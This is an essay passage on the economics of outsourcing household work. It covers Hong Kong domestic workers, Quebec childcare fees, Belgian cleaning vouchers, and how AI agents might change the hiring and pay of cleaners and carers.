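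An American crackdown on illegal immigration had the opposite effects, which makes the main finding more believable. From 2008, local police began sharing arrested people's fingerprints with immigration officials. East and Velásquez found that fewer low-skilled women then worked in household services and that the pay of those in such jobs rose by 2.3 percent. College-educated mothers of children under five worked 1.3 percent fewer hours.

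Families in Hong Kong can hand over nearly all their housework to foreign domestic workers. In *Outsourcing Household Production*, Cortés and Pan (2013) compared Hong Kong with Taiwan, which had a much smaller program for these workers. In each place, they tracked the gap in labor-force participation between mothers of preschool children and mothers of older children. They estimate that foreign workers raised the participation of the mothers of preschoolers by 10 to 14 percentage points relative to the other group. The help was also worth $130 to $200 a month more to the mothers of preschoolers than they paid for it.

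This change is much bigger than the American one, and a live-in helper does much more than a weekly cleaner. An agent that takes over a few hours of paperwork is more like the weekly cleaner.

Among families that hire similar help, only some may use it to earn more. *Does outsourcing of domestic work reduce gender inequality* followed 85,282 Israeli couples between 2000 and 2017 and found that hiring a domestic worker increased paid work only among highly educated women, which is consistent with the example of the $25 cleaner.

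### The families that domestic workers leave behind

In 2013, about 8.5 million women were working abroad as domestic workers. Seven in ten Filipino women who migrate do this work. Many leave their children behind, so the help that gives a mother in Hong Kong time for her job can deprive a family in the Philippines of a mother's daily care.

Cortés compared the children of Filipino mothers who went abroad with the children of fathers who did, using changes in foreign demand for workers that affected which parent left. Children whose mothers had left were more likely to fall behind in school, and differences in the money sent home didn't explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show whether the children would have done better if neither parent had left, because money from abroad can also pay for school and medical care.

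The workers often have little power. In Hong Kong, a foreign domestic worker has to live in her employer's home and can't change employers. She can renew her two-year visa for decades without gaining the right to stay permanently. Because she works in a private home, often with no relatives nearby, she may have nobody to turn to if her employer abuses her. Cortés cites research from Britain finding that weaker legal protection for migrant domestic workers led to significantly more physical abuse and exploitation.

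Washing machines and AI agents free a family's time without taking anyone away from another family, which is an advantage over hired help. But if agents lead well-paid families to hire more people, more children could grow up apart from a parent.

### Cheap daycare in Quebec

In September 1997, Quebec began capping parents' childcare fees at $5 a day. By 2000 the program covered all children under five. Labor-force participation among mothers of young children rose by 7 to 8 percentage points relative to the rest of Canada, according to CSLS's *The Economic Returns of Accessible and Affordable Child Care in Canada*.

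Some of these mothers would have worked anyway and left the child with a grandparent. NBER's *Childcare Subsidies and Parental Earnings* reports that 14 to 20 percent of families switched from parents or grandparents to formal care, while the share relying mainly on a relative fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Most of the new formal care therefore seems to have replaced care by parents.

The benefits to mothers lasted long after their children had started school. Baker, Gruber and Milligan (2026) found in *Investing in Mothers?* that mothers stayed in work more and that their hourly pay grew. The average effect on earnings reached 27 percent by age 50, according to Cleveland (2026) in *Child care investments really do pay off*. Higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments may eventually return 75 to 117 percent of the program's cost.

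Baker, Gruber and Milligan (2019), in *The Long-Run Impacts of a Universal Child Care Program*, found that groups of children with more access to the program later had worse health, lower life satisfaction and higher crime rates. Cheap care can help a mother's career but be worse for her child than the care it replaces.

The rest of Canada has since also cut its child care fees. By early 2025, eight provinces and territories charged an average of $10 a day or less, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *From Promise to Practice*. The paper describes the early effect on mothers' employment as modest. Desjardins (2026) reports that in 2025, labor force participation among mothers with children under six was still 9 percentage points lower outside Quebec than in it.

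One obstacle is a shortage of staff. CSLS finds that childcare workers' pay remains low and many jobs are vacant. A government can lower fees quickly, but it also has to pay enough to attract people to the work. An agent could help a parent find an open daycare place sooner, but it can't increase the number of places.

### Cleaning vouchers in Belgium

Belgium has used vouchers since 2004 to make cleaning, ironing and similar services cheaper. In 2014, a customer paid €9 for a voucher worth one hour of work and got €2.70 back in tax. The full cost was €22.04, so the state covered 71 percent of it. A company employed the cleaner, so the customer avoided the paperwork of being an employer.

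With the subsidy, hiring help depended less on earning much more than the helper. In 2012, voucher workers earned an average of €10.82 an hour before tax, and a cleaner could have hired another cleaner for about €6.30 an hour.

But the customers were still mostly educated and well-off. A poor family may prefer to spend €6.30 on food, and a parent who can't get extra hours at work can't use an hour of free time to earn money. Marx and Vandelannoote describe the scheme as, in effect, a "leisure and care time subsidy" for relatively affluent couples.

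EFSI now counts 1.2 million users, 150,000 workers and 150 million hours a year, or about two and a half hours a week for each user and 20 for each worker. At the 2014 subsidy rate, those hours would cost the state about €2.4 billion a year, before subtracting the taxes workers pay and the benefits they no longer claim.

The workers gained more than one would expect from the customers' incomes. Lens and colleagues find that the jobs are very good by the standards of domestic work, with full social security and open-ended contracts. According to *Subsidized Household Services and Informal Employment* (2023), the policy roughly halved informal purchases of household services.

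The Belgian voucher scheme was less successful at helping people who had no job. Many of the workers left steady jobs elsewhere to join it, so the state was paying to move them from one job to another. But *What does state-subsidized outsourcing of domestic work do for women's employment?* (2018) found that the scheme raised employment among both low-skilled and highly skilled women, whereas Marx and Vandelannoote had seen little evidence that customers worked more. The later study is better evidence because it compared employment rates before and after the vouchers were introduced, but other changes in the Belgian economy could have affected those rates.

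### What agents can do about care

An agent can find a carer, check her references, fit her visits around hospital appointments and pay her. It can't bathe a parent.

Robots might eventually do some of the physical work. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Neo could fetch things and do simple tidying, but 1X planned to have people control it remotely for chores it hadn't learned. For the same monthly price, a household could hire an experienced cleaner for about 20 hours at $25 an hour.

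For now, agents are more likely to change how people hire help than to replace it. *A transaction cost approach to outsourcing by households* (Raz-Yurovich, 2014) uses ideas that economists developed for companies to explain why households buy some work and do the rest themselves. Transaction costs are the costs of finding someone, agreeing on terms and checking the work, and agents could reduce all of these.

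High earners could benefit most from agents that arrange hired help. Suppose arranging an hour of help takes 15 minutes. At the take-home pay in the earlier example, that time is worth $15 to the high earner and $4 to the low earner, so the full cost of a $25 hour of help is $40 for the high earner and $29 for the low earner. An agent that did all the arranging would cut the full cost by 38 percent for the high earner and 14 percent for the low earner.

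A cleaner who comes every Thursday takes much less arranging than this, so the effect on regular cleaning should be small. It could be large for work that families need at short notice, such as a babysitter for Saturday night or someone to sit with a parent after an operation.

Agents could also change how much customers earn. If agents make lawyers and managers more productive, the gap in pay could widen and these people could hire more help, as in Krenz and Strulik's model. But agents also do office work, and a bookkeeper who loses her job to one may have to dismiss her cleaner or look for cleaning work herself. AI may therefore affect the demand for servants differently from factory automation.

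### Whose agent sets the price?

If only customers have agents, workers' pay could fall. Within a minute, a customer's agent could ask 30 cleaners for their lowest price and work out which of them most needs the job. Each cleaner would bargain alone, without knowing what the others had offered.

A cleaner also has more to lose from a bad deal than her customers do, because she sells her time every day. In the bargaining simulations described earlier, sellers with weak agents lost roughly a tenth of the price, and buyers with weak agents lost much less. If a cleaner who charges $25 an hour for 30 hours a week got 10 percent less, she would lose $75 a week, while her customer would save $5 on a two-hour visit.

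Households may not press hard for lower pay. Someone who trusts a cleaner with the house keys has a good reason to keep her, even if an agent finds a cheaper one. The pressure on pay should be greater for one-off jobs, where customers have no relationship to protect.

Workers could use agents too. Suppose a cleaner is out of the house for eight hours a day but gets paid for only six, because she spends the other two traveling between customers. If her agent finds customers who live closer together, so she gets paid for seven, her income rises by 17 percent at the same hourly rate.

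If every cleaner did this, they would have 17 percent more hours to sell, and the hourly price would probably fall. Stigler estimated that when the wages of American servants fell by 1 percent, families hired 2.3 percent more of them. If that held for cleaning hours today, the price would have to fall by about 6 or 7 percent to sell the extra hours, and each cleaner would earn about 9 percent more instead of 17. The estimate is old and rough, but customers would probably get part of the gain.

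An agent could help immigrant workers in particular by translating a contract or a customer's instructions. Cortés calculates that close to 40 percent of foreign-born household workers in the United States don't speak English well. In Hong Kong, Filipino workers earn more than Indonesians mainly because they speak better English, so translation might also reduce differences in pay.

Agents might also make it easier to employ someone legally, by registering a nanny and calculating the tax. Belgium's experience with vouchers is encouraging but hard to apply to agents, because the vouchers made legal help much cheaper as well as simpler. An agent would remove only the paperwork, so a family that pays cash to avoid tax would still have a reason to.

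Some workers can't use the information an agent gives them. An undocumented cleaner may be afraid to claim unpaid wages if the claim reveals where she works. In Hong Kong, an agent could show a domestic worker that the family next door pays more, but her visa wouldn't let her work for them.
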